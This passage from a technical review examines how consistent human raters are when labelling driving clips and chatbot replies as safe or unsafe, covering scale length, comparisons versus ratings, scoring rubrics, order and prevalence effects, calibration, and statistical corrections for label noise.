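| 2 | 0.88 | 78.6 | 86.6 | 17.8 |
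| 3 | 0.86 | 81.4 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 83.7 | 85.1 | 63.7 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 82.3 | 83.5 | 69.0 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 81.0 | 82.1 | 72.9 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 83.2 | 82.9 | 76.0 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 73.1 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 74.1 | 70.6 | 79.3 |

Reliability was highest with eight or nine categories. The two-category scale was significantly less reliable than every scale with six to ten, and the 101-point scale was significantly less reliable than those with eight and nine. These results partly support the idea that people struggle with very fine numerical scales, but two categories were no more reliable than 101.

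People found two-category scales quick to use but rated them less easy than every scale with three to ten categories, perhaps because neither answer quite matched their opinion. A rater who thinks a clip is slightly risky may likewise find that neither "safe" nor "unsafe" quite fits.

These correlations don't settle the matter, because correlation favours long scales, whereas counting exact repeats favours short ones. Suppose a rater's impressions of a set of clips on two occasions correlate at 0.80. If she only says whether each clip is in the more dangerous half, the correlation between her two sets of labels drops to about 0.59, assuming her impressions follow a bell curve. Yet she would repeat about 80% of those labels, while she would rarely repeat an exact score out of 100. A researcher could therefore use the same judgments to argue that labels are either more or less consistent than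 numerical scores.

Preston and Colman acknowledge that short scales restrict correlations in this way, though they regard it as a real drawback of having so few categories. A second limitation, which matters more for safety labels, is that each person rated only one shop or restaurant, so the correlations were calculated across people. Someone who rates everything generously will do so again two weeks later, which raises the reliability. With driving clips, a developer needs to know whether one rater can tell the clips apart the same way twice, which consistent generosity doesn't show.

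Earlier experiments had produced mixed results. Preston and Colman review work from the 1950s in which retest reliability was about the same for scales with two, three, five, seven and nine categories, and a 1971 study of scales with 2 to 19 categories, which concluded that two could be enough. These studies suggest that two categories sometimes work as well as a larger number, but not that they work better.

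*How continuous is continuous enough?* (Yang, Sung and Chou, 2026) compared ten response formats, from five categories to a continuous slider, on a test of career interests taken by 3,434 Taiwanese school pupils. Different classes used different combinations of formats. The least reliable of the test's six parts measured interest in practical work. Its reliability rose from 0.63 with five categories to 0.73 with seven and 0.77 with nine, stayed between 0.76 and 0.80 up to 20 categories, and reached 0.84 with the slider. Across all six parts, the gains slowed markedly after seven or eight categories.

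The pupils answered in one sitting, and the researchers estimated reliability with a statistical model of how the answers fitted together, so the figures don't directly show whether a pupil would give the same answer a month later. The study also didn't test a two-category format. Still, the pupils' answers were no less reliable when they used a slider, which is evidence against the idea that people can't cope with fine scales.

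The researchers' simulations also suggest that a coarse scale does little harm when a test has many questions. Moving from three categories to a continuous scale raised reliability from 0.81 to 0.86 with 11 questions, but only from 0.97 to 0.98 with 61. A learning algorithm that pools thousands of labels may therefore lose less by using two categories than a short questionnaire does, provided that enough of the labelled clips are near the line between safe and unsafe.

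Smaller studies and reviews show a similar pattern, though the best number of categories differs slightly. In *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales*, reliability was 0.64 to 0.67 with four categories and 0.72 to 0.82 with eleven. *Literature review to assemble the evidence for response scales*, which covers questionnaires for medical patients, includes an analysis that found four to six categories best. When questions had more than six, analysts typically had to merge some categories to make their statistical model fit.

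Part of the apparent advantage of longer scales may come from habits in how people use them. Some people favour the ends of a scale and others avoid them. *Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage* cites research in which these habits accounted for up to 25% of the variation in scores. Because each person's habit is stable, it can raise reliability without making the scores more accurate. Longer scales leave more room for these habits, which in one experiment accounted for a larger share of the variation with six categories than with four. In safety ratings, the same habits would look like differences in strictness.

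None of this research concerned machine behaviour, but some evidence on safety ratings is relevant. The raters who scored a simulated robot's disturbance of people from 0 to 100 had an average within-rater kappa of 0.85, so people can be quite consistent with numbers if they have clear guidelines. In the ICAT study of physical accidents, annotators agreed with one another better on yes-or-no labels than on graded severity. The difference may come from what they had to judge rather than from the type of label, since the yes-or-no questions were about how a scene began and what triggered the accident, while the graded one was about how bad the outcome was.

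A fair test would show the same people the same clips twice in each format, some weeks apart. The researchers would then turn the numerical scores into labels by calling every score above a cut-off unsafe, choosing the cut-off so that both formats flag the same share of clips. If people are more consistent with binary labels, the labels they gave directly should repeat more often than the ones derived from their scores. This would avoid both the bias towards short scales when measuring exact repeats and the bias towards long scales when measuring correlations.

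### Ratings in reinforcement learning

A developer wants a well-trained policy rather than the reliable scores that questionnaire researchers want. White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, varied the number of rating categories and measured how well the trained policy performed. In their method, a person watches one short clip at a time and rates it, for example, as "very bad", "bad", "good" or "very good". The algorithm learns a reward function from these ratings, using a model of how likely each rating is given the clip's predicted reward.

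In the first experiment with human ratings, one of the researchers taught a simulated robot called Cheetah to run by rating its behaviour. The researcher tried every number of rating categories from two to eight, with three training runs for each. The robot learned better with three to seven categories than with two or eight. White and colleagues suggest that raters can easily attach a meaning to each category when there are only a few, but struggle to rate consistently when there are too many.

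That may be right, but the experiment measured the robot's reward, not the rater's consistency. The result with two categories could have been poor even if every label was correct, because each label carried little information. The poor result with eight could also have another cause, as the team's simulations show.

In these simulations, a program rated clips of two other robots according to each clip's true reward. With Walker, a two-legged robot, performance improved as the number of rating categories rose, and with five or six categories the method did better than learning from comparisons. With Quadruped, a four-legged robot, performance fell as the number of categories rose, and the method did better than learning from comparisons with two or three categories.

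The simulated ratings were perfectly consistent, so inconsistency can't have caused the decline with Quadruped. White and colleagues suspect the cause was the category boundaries, which they had spaced evenly over the whole range of possible rewards. Because extra categories can make learning worse even when ratings are consistent, the drop at eight categories in the human experiment is weak evidence that the rater had trouble with the scale. The evidence is weaker still because it came from one person and three runs.

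The researchers then recruited 20 people who did not know the simulated robots. Seven worked with Cheetah, seven with a swimming robot, and six tried to teach a one-legged hopping robot to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes rating single clips and 30 minutes comparing pairs of clips, in random order. The clips lasted one or two seconds. Although the rating method allows any number of categories, the participants had only two, so this study compared binary labels with pairwise choices and did not test graded scores.

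On average, people gave 14.0 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons. White and colleagues conclude that ratings are easier and more efficient to give. But each comparison involves two clips, so people judged about 17 clips a minute when comparing, slightly more than when rating. Each rating took less time because there was less to watch, so the difference in speed does not show that judging a single clip is easier.

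Speed also varies a great deal between groups of people. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took an average of three to five seconds to compare clips of the same length, or 12 to 20 comparisons a minute, which is at least as fast as the ratings in the later study. Some contractors made several thousand comparisons for a task, which may have made them quick.

The robots trained on ratings did as well as or better than those trained on comparisons. With Cheetah, the average results were similar, partly because one person's ratings produced a very bad policy. White and colleagues also report averages for the three most successful participants, among whom ratings were consistently ahead. These participants were chosen after the results were known, so the difference may partly reflect luck. The backflip had no score to compare, so the researchers watched videos of the best policies and judged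 that ratings had produced the better flip.

Because participants had equal time for each method, they supplied many more ratings than comparisons. With Cheetah, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating because the two clips often looked very similar, yet the average results were about the same. Each comparison may therefore have given the algorithm more information than each rating. A developer who pays raters by the hour will care more about the total information collected, but one with a limited number of dangerous clips might prefer comparisons.

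In questionnaires afterwards, participants described comparisons as more demanding and more discouraging than ratings, and felt they had done the task better with ratings, but they liked the two equally. One participant preferred comparisons because they were more challenging.

People in the two human experiments judged how fast a robot ran or swam, or whether it did a backflip, rather than whether it behaved safely. It is easier to label a backflip "good" or "bad" than to label a near miss "safe" or "unsafe". Nobody rated the same clips twice. White and colleagues note that raters may become inconsistent as they tire or lose attention, but leave measuring this to future work.

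### What comparisons gain and lose

The main advantage of comparisons is that raters don't need a shared scale. A strict rater might score two overtaking manoeuvres 7 and 9 for danger, while a lenient one might score them 2 and 4. With a cut-off at 5, they would disagree about both labels, but they would pick the same manoeuvre as the safer. Becoming more lenient during the week would not by itself change a rater's comparisons.

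Comparisons are still subject to random errors, however, and can make them more frequent. Suppose clips with a danger above 5 count as unsafe, and a rater's impression of any clip contains a random error with a standard deviation of one point. If she watches a clip with a true danger of 6, she will wrongly call it safe about 16% of the time. If she compares it with a clip at 5, she will wrongly choose it as the safer of the two about 24% of the time, because her impressions of both clips contain random error.

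Now suppose she is in a lenient mood and everything seems one point less dangerous. Her label for the clip at 6 will be wrong half the time. Her comparison will still be wrong 24% of the time, because the mood affects both clips equally.

Comparisons should make judgements more consistent when raters differ mainly in strictness, but they should help much less when strictness accounts for little of the noise, as in the Norwegian grant reviews. They also don't remove a rater's reactions to particular features of a clip. A rater who is afraid of lorries will choose the clip without a lorry, even if the other clip is safer.

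Some pairs are harder to compare than others. Choosing between a collision and an uneventful drive is easy, but the algorithm would learn little from the answer that it couldn't have predicted. Comparing two similar near misses would be more informative, but people take longer over it and make more mistakes. Christiano and colleagues let raters say that two clips were equally good or that they couldn't compare them, and left the pairs that raters couldn't compare out of the training data. This spares raters from guessing, but a developer who discards such answers should record how many there were.

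There is good evidence that real people's comparisons are usable for training. In simulated robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that human comparisons were between half as efficient and fully as efficient as error-free comparisons from a program. In most of the video games, human comparisons worked as well as the program's or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer comparisons from the program. The researchers' possible explanations for the shortfall include human error, disagreement between contractors and the uneven pace at which labels arrived. Each task had only one training run with human feedback, and one of the researchers supplied that feedback for two of the robots.

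People occasionally did better than the program. They had been told to prefer clips in which Ant, a four-legged robot, stood upright, and this helped it learn. In a driving game, they tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars, while the true reward came only from passing them. A comparison lets people credit small improvements like these, which a label of "good" or "bad" may not capture.

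For safety, the main drawback of comparisons is that both clips may be unacceptable. As White and colleagues put it, the rater can't say, "A is better than B, but they're both bad!" Suppose one car misses a cyclist by 20 centimetres and another misses by 40. The rater will choose the second car, just as they would choose a car that passes at three metres over one that passes at two. The algorithm can't learn from these two answers that the first pair was dangerous and the second was not, so comparisons alone can't show where a safety limit should be. The option "equally good" doesn't help, because it applies to two harmless clips as well as to two equally bad collisions.

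Safe/unsafe labels don't help distinguish between clips that all get the same label, as with long segments from the untrained driving policies in the RLSF experiments. Comparisons would still have shown which of those segments were less unsafe. Later in training, when most clips are safe, raters making comparisons often have to choose between two uneventful drives, and their choice may depend on something unrelated to safety, such as how smooth the ride looked.

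Developers can therefore combine ratings and comparisons, as Li and colleagues do. White and colleagues propose starting with ratings, which quickly give a rough picture, and then refining it with comparisons. Their ratings can't distinguish between clips in the same category, so comparisons would add most for those pairs.

A graded scale can also include the safe/unsafe decision. With four categories (clearly safe, probably safe, probably unsafe, clearly unsafe), the rater still decides whether a clip is safe or unsafe, and a developer can merge the categories in pairs to get binary labels. If the rater moves a clip from "clearly safe" to "probably safe" on a second viewing, the merged label stays the same. If she moves it from "probably safe" to "probably unsafe", the developer can see that she was unsure both times, whereas binary labels would show only a complete reversal.

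## How rubrics, anchors and order shift a rating

A rater may score the same clip differently on the same 0 to 10 scale depending on whether the instructions list which faults lower the score or let her decide what a 6 means. Her score can also depend on the clips she has just watched. These differences can look like carelessness even when she is paying full attention.

### A score built from deductions

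Waymo's raters use a detailed rubric to score trajectories, the paths a car might take over the next five seconds. The scores are for a dataset on end-to-end driving, in which one model turns camera images directly into a planned path. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset's 4,021 segments of real driving, chosen because they contain rare problems such as a flock of birds in the road.

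For the critical moment in a scene, a prediction model proposes up to 64 trajectories, and software cuts them to a varied set of usually fewer than 12. A rater picks three, at least one of which must be appropriate. Each starts with 10 points. She takes off 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. When several faults occur together, she may take off more at her discretion. Without that extra deduction, the totals work out like this:

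| Faults | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 10 − 2 | 8 |
| Needless braking, inefficiency | 10 − 1 − 1 | 8 |
| Near miss, late reaction | 10 − 2 − 2 | 6 |
| Late reaction, needless braking, inefficiency | 10 − 2 − 1 − 1 | 6 |
| Illegal move, late reaction, inefficiency | 10 − 2 − 2 − 1 | 5 |
| All five kinds | 10 − 2 − 2 − 2 − 1 − 1 | 2 |

Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the lowest score for a trajectory that is safe and feasible. A trajectory whose only fault is a near miss therefore passes easily, while an illegal, late and inefficient one fails even if the rater found no safety fault. The rubric deducts 2 points for a collision, the same as for a near miss. If a car hits someone, a rater would probably also deduct points for a late reaction and then adjust the score at her discretion, but the rubric sets no amount for that adjustment, so scores for the worst trajectories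 depend most on the individual rater.

The five kinds of fault can be present or absent in 32 combinations, 16 of which include a safety fault. Six of those 16 still total 6 points or more, and only a total of 9 or 10 rules out a safety fault. The total is a reasonable summary of driving quality, but a developer who wants a safety cost should record the safety mark separately.

Fixed deductions should make raters more alike in strictness. Raters must still judge whether a pass was close enough to be a near miss, and each disagreement shifts the total by 2 points. Xu and colleagues report no measure of agreement, either between raters or between one rater's scores on two occasions. Raters also choose which trajectories to score, so two people might not score the same three. A reliability study would have to assign the trajectories in advance.

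### Scoring a plan that nobody rated

Raters can't score every path that a new model plans, so Xu and colleagues compare each plan with the three scored trajectories. Their Rater Feedback Score (RFS) checks the car's planned position after three and five seconds. Each scored trajectory has a rectangular "trust region" around it. When the car is moving at 11 metres per second or faster, the region extends 1 metre to each side and 4 metres ahead and behind at three seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres at five seconds. Below 1.4 metres per second, these distances halve.

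A plan inside the region gets the rater's full score. Outside it,

score = rater's score × 0.1^(e − 1)

where e is the plan's error divided by the distance allowed, sideways or lengthwise, whichever ratio is larger. The RFS takes the best result from the three trajectories at each time, averages the two times, and raises any result below 4 to 4.

Suppose a fast car's plan is 1.5 metres to the side of a trajectory that scored 10, and far from the other two trajectories. At three seconds, e is 1.5 and the score is 10 × 0.1^0.5 ≈ 3.2. If the plan is still 1.5 metres off at five seconds, it is inside the wider region and gets 10, so the RFS is 6.6.

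The regions are large for a measure of safety. If a trajectory rated 10 passes a cyclist with 80 centimetres to spare, a plan that runs 90 centimetres closer hits her and can still score 10. The minimum score of 4 also hides differences among bad plans. A model that copies a trajectory rated 2 gets 4, and so does a model that turns right when all three rated trajectories turn left.

These details can affect how a car learns to drive. Poutine, the highest-scoring of six models that Xu and colleagues describe in detail, used the RFS as its reward in reinforcement learning. Training on this reward builds the rubric's deductions into the policy, so avoiding a near miss is worth no more than avoiding one instance of needless braking plus one inefficient manoeuvre.

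### Asking about safety separately

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of the chatbot's replies as the training signal. Annotators first checked each reply against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it raised no concern in any of them. They then compared pairs of replies to the same prompt, separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

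Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan is more helpful than a refusal but far more harmful. An annotator who must choose the better reply has to decide how much each quality counts, and other annotators may weigh them differently.

Dai and colleagues also collected single overall preferences for replies from the first round of training. The last column below gives estimates of kappa, based on the assumption that either reply was equally likely to win.

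| Question | Agreement between annotators | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Which is more helpful? | 69.00% | 0.38 |
| Which is safer? | 66.53% | 0.33 |
| Which is better overall? | 61.65% | 0.23 |

Asking separate questions helped, but agreement about safety remained low. Many of the choices were probably close, since annotators had labelled both replies safe or both unsafe in about 85% of the first-round pairs.

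The researchers also checked at least 10% of each batch themselves. Their agreement with the annotators fell from at least 90% with separate questions to below 80% with the overall one. The 90% was a condition for accepting a batch, so it overstates how well annotators did before any rejections. The drop still suggests that the overall question was harder to answer as the researchers intended.

All these results concern text. The robot-navigation study is more relevant to autonomous behaviour, and its raters agreed less with themselves when one score had to cover both disturbance and efficiency.

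The separate safe/unsafe labels also improved the cost model. When Dai and colleagues trained it only on comparisons of harmlessness, it predicted the safety labels with 55.4% accuracy, little better than guessing. Training on the labels as well raised accuracy to 95.6%. This is evidence from real annotators that comparisons alone don't show where a safety limit lies.

### The pull of what came before

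The previous item can change a rater's answer even when the question is well worded. *Sequential Effects in Judgements of Attractiveness* describes an analysis of the "Idol" television contests, in which singers tended to get worse evaluations after a weak contestant than after a strong one. Psychologists call this pull towards the previous judgment "assimilation", and a push away from it "contrast". Judges' scores for gymnasts showed assimilation when the judges believed the gymnasts shared a nationality, and contrast when they believed the nationalities differed.

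To measure the pull, researchers have to separate the previous item from the score it received. *Sequential biases on subjective judgments* does this for ratings of faces, with 25 participants and 160 trials each, using the equation

Rₜ = β₀ + β₁Sₜ + β₂Rₜ₋₁ + β₃Sₜ₋₁ + ε

Rₜ is the participant's current rating and Sₜ is the face's average rating from an earlier group. Rₜ₋₁ and Sₜ₋₁ are the same quantities for the previous face, and ε is the remaining error. If β₂ were 0.1 for driving clips, a clip would be rated 0.6 points higher after a clip scored 9 than after an equally dangerous clip scored 3.

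An experiment with a virtual dog shows that earlier behaviour can strongly affect feedback. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people to train the dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden cells. After each step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from an electric shock to praise and treats.

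The researchers had programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. In its first two runs, it crossed the forbidden cells ("bad"), took a safe detour ("alright") or took the shortest safe route ("good"). In the third run, it always took the safe detour. The table shows the feedback for its first step.

| Behaviour in the first two runs | Median feedback | Mean feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +24 | +9.8 |
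| Alright | −23.5 | −18.3 |
| Good | −18 | −10.8 |

People rewarded the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. The difference between the "alright" and "good" groups was not statistically significant. Participants also knew from the start how good their dog was supposed to be and were trying to teach it, so order alone does not explain the result.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback is useful for teaching, because praise for an improvement shows the learner how to change its behaviour. But the same feedback is a poor basis for a safety cost. The detour avoided every forbidden cell in all three groups, yet an algorithm that treated negative feedback as a sign of danger would have learned from two of the groups that the detour was unsafe.

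### When unsafe behaviour becomes rare

The mix of items can also move the boundary between two categories. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, half of the dots always came from the blue end of the range. For the others, that share fell from 50% to 6% over the 150 trials after the first 200 dots. By the end, the second group was giving the answer "blue" to dots it had earlier said were not blue.

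The same thing happened with judgments closer to safety. In an experiment with 48 students, threatening faces became rare for half of them, and those students began to see milder faces as threatening. In another experiment, 84 students reviewed research proposals, and the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4% for half of the students. Those students became more likely to reject ethically ambiguous proposals.

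Warning students that blue dots would become rarer didn't prevent the shift, and neither did asking them to be consistent. Offering a $10 bonus to the most consistent students reduced the shift but did not remove it.

One explanation is the range-frequency model, which the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed in 1965. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, which repeated the colour result, reports that the model can predict the size and speed of the shift. In its simplest form:

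judgment = w × (item's position in the range) + (1 − w) × (share of items that rank below it)

Suppose a policy's clips range in danger from 0 to 10, and one clip at 4 is more dangerous than 40% of them. If w is 0.5, the judgment of that clip is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. After training, the range is the same but 90% of clips are less dangerous than this one, so the judgment rises to 0.65. A rater who calls anything above 0.5 unsafe would now label the clip unsafe, although it is as dangerous as before.

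Successful training produces this kind of change. Annotators labelled about 51% of replies unsafe in the first-round pairs that Dai and colleagues collected, and about 11% in the third round, although the prompts had changed too. If the annotators had become stricter between those rounds, the true improvement would be larger than the drop in unsafe labels.

Rarity can also have the opposite effect, making people less likely to report dangers. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, analysed experiments in which licensed drivers watched dashcam clips lasting a third of a second and reported any hazard needing an immediate response. In most of the experiments, hazards appeared in 50% of clips in one session and 4% in the other. A separate group of 48 drivers had rated each clip's danger from 0 to 1, which let the researchers estimate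 how dangerous a clip had to be before drivers reported a hazard half the time.

This threshold was 0.30 higher in the session with rare hazards when drivers were told after every answer whether they had been right, and 0.13 higher when they were not. Even among the most dangerous quarter of hazards, drivers with feedback missed at least twice as large a share when hazards were rare. People who can replay a six-second clip may miss fewer hazards.

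People show the same reluctance in visual search, such as looking for weapons in luggage X-rays. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one was higher by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The 1.8 figure may be too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects.

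Feedback after every answer increased the shift, likely because, when targets are rare, most of it confirms that no target was there. The next table adds results for skin lesions, from *How one block of trials influences the next*, and for cancerous blood cells, as Caruso and colleagues summarise them.

| What people looked for | Rare targets, no feedback | Rare targets, feedback after each answer |
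|---|---|---|
| Blue dots, threatening faces, unethical proposals | Reported more readily | Reported less readily, in similar tasks |
| Dangerous skin lesions | Slightly more readily, but not significantly | Less readily |
| Cancerous blood cells | No significant change | Less readily |
| Road hazards | Slightly less readily | Less readily |

People who label an autonomous system's behaviour seldom get feedback on each answer, because giving it would require already knowing the right answer. Their standards could therefore become stricter or more lenient. Song and Wolfe's road-hazard result is the closest to driving labels, but they suggest that the wide variety of their clips may have hidden a shift towards strictness.

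Ratings become misleading whether a rater grows stricter or more lenient during training. In a hypothetical example, 100 clips from an early policy include 40 dangerous ones and 20 borderline ones, and 100 clips from after training include 5 dangerous and 20 borderline. A rater with a fixed standard flags 40 clips and then 5. If she starts to flag the borderline clips as well, she flags 25 the second time, which hides much of the improvement. The algorithm also receives contradictory labels for the same borderline behaviour. If she instead begins to miss 40% of the dangerous clips, she flags only 3, and the policy's learned cost may fall below the threshold before the policy is safe.

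### Fatigue and practice

Working for a long time did not by itself noticeably shift average answers in Levari and colleagues' experiments, where some participants saw the same mix of items throughout. In the first colour experiment, these students' average answers were almost identical in the first 200 trials and the last 200. Average answers from participants who saw an unchanging mix also held steady over 800 faces and 240 research proposals.

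An average can stay steady while individuals change in opposite directions. The statistical model for the colour experiment fitted significantly better when each student's answers could follow their own trend over the session, which suggests that some students drifted. The students also finished in one sitting and could rest after every 50 dots. Someone who labels driving clips for weeks has more time to tire, learn or forget the guidelines.

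### Keeping the standard in place

Labelled anchors are the easiest remedy, but there is only weak evidence that they prevent these shifts. The robot-navigation study had a label every 20 points and high within-rater agreement, but no comparison group used an unlabelled scale. In the virtual-dog experiment, people scored the same step very differently even though the slider was labelled. Its labels described how to treat the dog, but not which behaviour deserved that treatment. An anchor such as "8: another road user had to brake or swerve" gives a rater something to check in the clip and should be harder to reinterpret than "very dangerous".

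Calibration clips, which have known answers, have better support. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments that inserted short blocks with many targets and feedback on every answer between longer blocks with few targets and no feedback. People became more willing to report targets, and this lasted into the blocks where targets were rare. The proportion of targets in the calibration block matters. In the skin-lesion study, a block with feedback but few targets made people more reluctant to report targets in the next block. Similarly, *When experience does not promote expertise*, on security professionals who missed rare fake identity documents, advises against using feedback to correct such misses.

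Calibration of this kind moves a rater's threshold without making her better at spotting danger, so she will miss fewer hazards but raise more false alarms. Feedback can also push her too far. Caruso and colleagues describe a breast-screening experiment in which exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made people report too many. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting extra test images did not raise sensitivity above that of double screening. A developer may gain as much by paying a second rater to judge each clip.

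Calibration clips can also measure drift if raters score the same ones every week without feedback. If a rater's average for the same 20 clips rises from 4.1 to 4.9, her standard has probably moved by about 0.8 points. The developer can then adjust her recent scores or ask her to redo some of them. The clips should include borderline cases, because obvious collisions will get the same score even if her standard has shifted.

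Showing each rater the clips in a different random order stops the influence of the previous clip from always favouring the same clips, though it doesn't remove that influence. If everyone watches a harmless lane change straight after a crash, the crash may distort all their scores for the lane change in the same direction and inflate their apparent agreement. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* suggests measuring this effect by having people rate the same items twice, in either the same order or a new one. If order matters, repeated ratings should differ more when the order changes.

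Shuffling only the newest policy's clips won't help when nearly all of them are safe. A developer can mix in older clips to keep the share of dangerous ones roughly constant, as it was for the students whose average answers held steady. If 5 of 100 new clips are dangerous, adding 36 dangerous clips from earlier training brings the share back to about 30%. The old clips already have labels, so comparing those labels with the new ratings also tests for drift. The added clips increase viewing time by about a third.

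## Models of an inconsistent rater

Calibration clips and random order can reduce rating errors, but some will remain. An algorithm that learns a cost function from the labels therefore needs an assumption about how often raters are wrong, and when. In some models the chance of an error is constant, and in others it depends on whether the behaviour is truly unsafe, how dangerous it is, or who is judging it.

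Suppose a policy produces 10,000 driving segments, 200 of them unsafe, and a rater misses 20% of the unsafe segments and flags 5% of the safe ones as unsafe.

| | Labelled unsafe | Labelled safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Truly safe | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

The rater flags 650 segments, but only 160, about 25%, are unsafe. Safe segments outnumber unsafe ones by 49 to 1, so even a small false-alarm rate produces more false flags than correct ones.

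### One error rate for every label

The simplest model has a single number:

P(label is wrong) = ε

The rater in the example mislabels 40 + 490 = 530 segments, so ε is 5.3%. At that rate she would miss about 11 of the 200 unsafe segments, but she misses 40. An algorithm using this model would estimate about a 0.1% chance that a segment labelled "safe" is unsafe, while the true figure is 0.4%.

The model's advantage is that a developer can fit it by showing a rater the same segments twice. If her errors on the two viewings are independent, she changes a label with probability 2ε(1 − ε). The rater in the example would change about 10% of her labels, which gives an ε of 5.3%. But an error she makes on both viewings doesn't change the label, so estimates of ε from real repeats will tend to be too low.

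For comparisons between two clips, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random. They reasoned that people always make some mistakes, even when one clip is far better than the other. Half of all random answers are right, so the model's error rate never drops below 5%. They did not estimate the 10% from their contractors' answers.

### Separate rates for misses and false alarms

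With two error rates, m for misses and f for false alarms, the share of segments that a rater flags is

p = (1 − m) × u + f × (1 − u)

where u is the share that are truly unsafe. Solving for u gives

u = (p − f) / (1 − m − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and researchers now often apply it to AI judges, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does. In the example, p is 6.5%, so u = (0.065 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.05) = 0.015 / 0.75 = 2%, the correct value. The next table shows what happens if the developer assumes the wrong error rates.

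| Assumed miss rate | Assumed false-alarm rate | Estimated share unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (correct) | 5% (correct) | 2.0% |
| 10% | 5% | 1.8% |
| 30% | 5% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 3% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 7% | −0.7% |

A ten-point error in the assumed miss rate hardly changes the estimate, but a two-point error in the assumed false-alarm rate more than doubles it or makes it negative. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, a review of medical research, also warn that the estimate can be negative and that false alarms usually bias it more than misses do. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative estimates with zero. Doing this with safety labels would be dangerous, because a zero would suggest that the policy is safe when the negative estimate shows that an assumed rate is wrong or the sample is too small.

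False alarms matter less when unsafe items are common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used an automatic classifier to look for security vulnerabilities in skills, which are add-on packages for AI agents. The classifier missed 17.5% of vulnerable skills and wrongly flagged 5.8% of harmless ones. Misses lowered the flagged share by about 4.6 points and false alarms raised it by 4.3, so the correction only changed it from 26.1% to 26.5%. In the driving example, misses lower the share by 0.4 points and false alarms raise it by 4.9.

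To measure the two rates, a developer needs segments whose true status is known, and she needs many of them when hazards are rare. If she checks the rater on 200 verified safe segments, the estimated false-alarm rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points. That error alone gives the corrected share of unsafe segments a standard error of 2 points, as large as the share itself. Reducing the standard error of the corrected share to half a point would take about 3,200 verified safe segments.

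Published corrections have had this problem too. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used 48 verified items per condition to correct an automatic scorer of AI responses. The correction cut the difference between two conditions from 11.3 percentage points to 3.2, but the interval around the corrected difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when 1 − m − f is small, because dividing by a number close to zero magnifies any error in the numerator. A judge with an 80% miss rate and no false alarms would flag 10% of cases if half were defective. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of the known types of defect in conversations with transaction agents. The judge flagged nothing in one set of conversations, and nobody had measured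 its false-alarm rate. The paper therefore gives no corrected estimate and treats the absence of flags as almost no evidence about how common defects were.

These corrections concern automatic judges, and they assume that error rates are the same on the verified items as on the rest. That assumption is riskier with human raters. In the road-hazard experiments, drivers became less willing to report a hazard when hazards were rare. If a developer measures error rates on a batch with many hazards, those rates may be wrong for ordinary driving.

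### Majority votes and shared blind spots

Suppose three raters with the same error rates label every segment, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority misses an unsafe segment 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of the time and flags a safe one 0.7% of the time. It flags about 250 segments, of which 179, or 72%, are unsafe.

Most of the gain comes from false alarms, which fall from 490 to 71, but only if different raters raise them on different segments. Suppose instead that 2% of safe segments look alarming to everyone, perhaps because the camera makes gaps seem shorter, and that 10% of unsafe segments contain a hazard nobody can see. Each rater still misjudges 20% of unsafe segments and 5% of safe ones overall, and the remaining errors are independent.

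| Who decides | Segments flagged | Truly unsafe among them |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 650 | 160 (25%) |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 250 | 179 (72%) |
| Majority of three, partly shared errors | 396 | 174 (44%) |
| Majority of three, identical errors | 650 | 160 (25%) |

When raters share some of their errors, adding more raters can't correct the false alarms on the 196 safe segments that everyone judges unsafe, or reveal the 20 hidden hazards. A different camera angle would help more than a fourth rater.

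### Correcting the training loss

The Rogan–Gladen correction adjusts a total but doesn't show which labels are wrong. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues showed in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013) that an algorithm can still learn from the individual labels if the developer knows the error rates. Their method changes the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise.

Let L(unsafe) be the loss that a prediction would receive if the true label were "unsafe", and L(safe) the loss if it were "safe". The algorithm sees only the rater's label, so the researchers looked for replacement losses, L\*, that are correct on average:

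for unsafe segments: (1 − m) × L\*(unsafe) + m × L\*(safe) = L(unsafe)

for safe segments: (1 − f) × L\*(safe) + f × L\*(unsafe) = L(safe)

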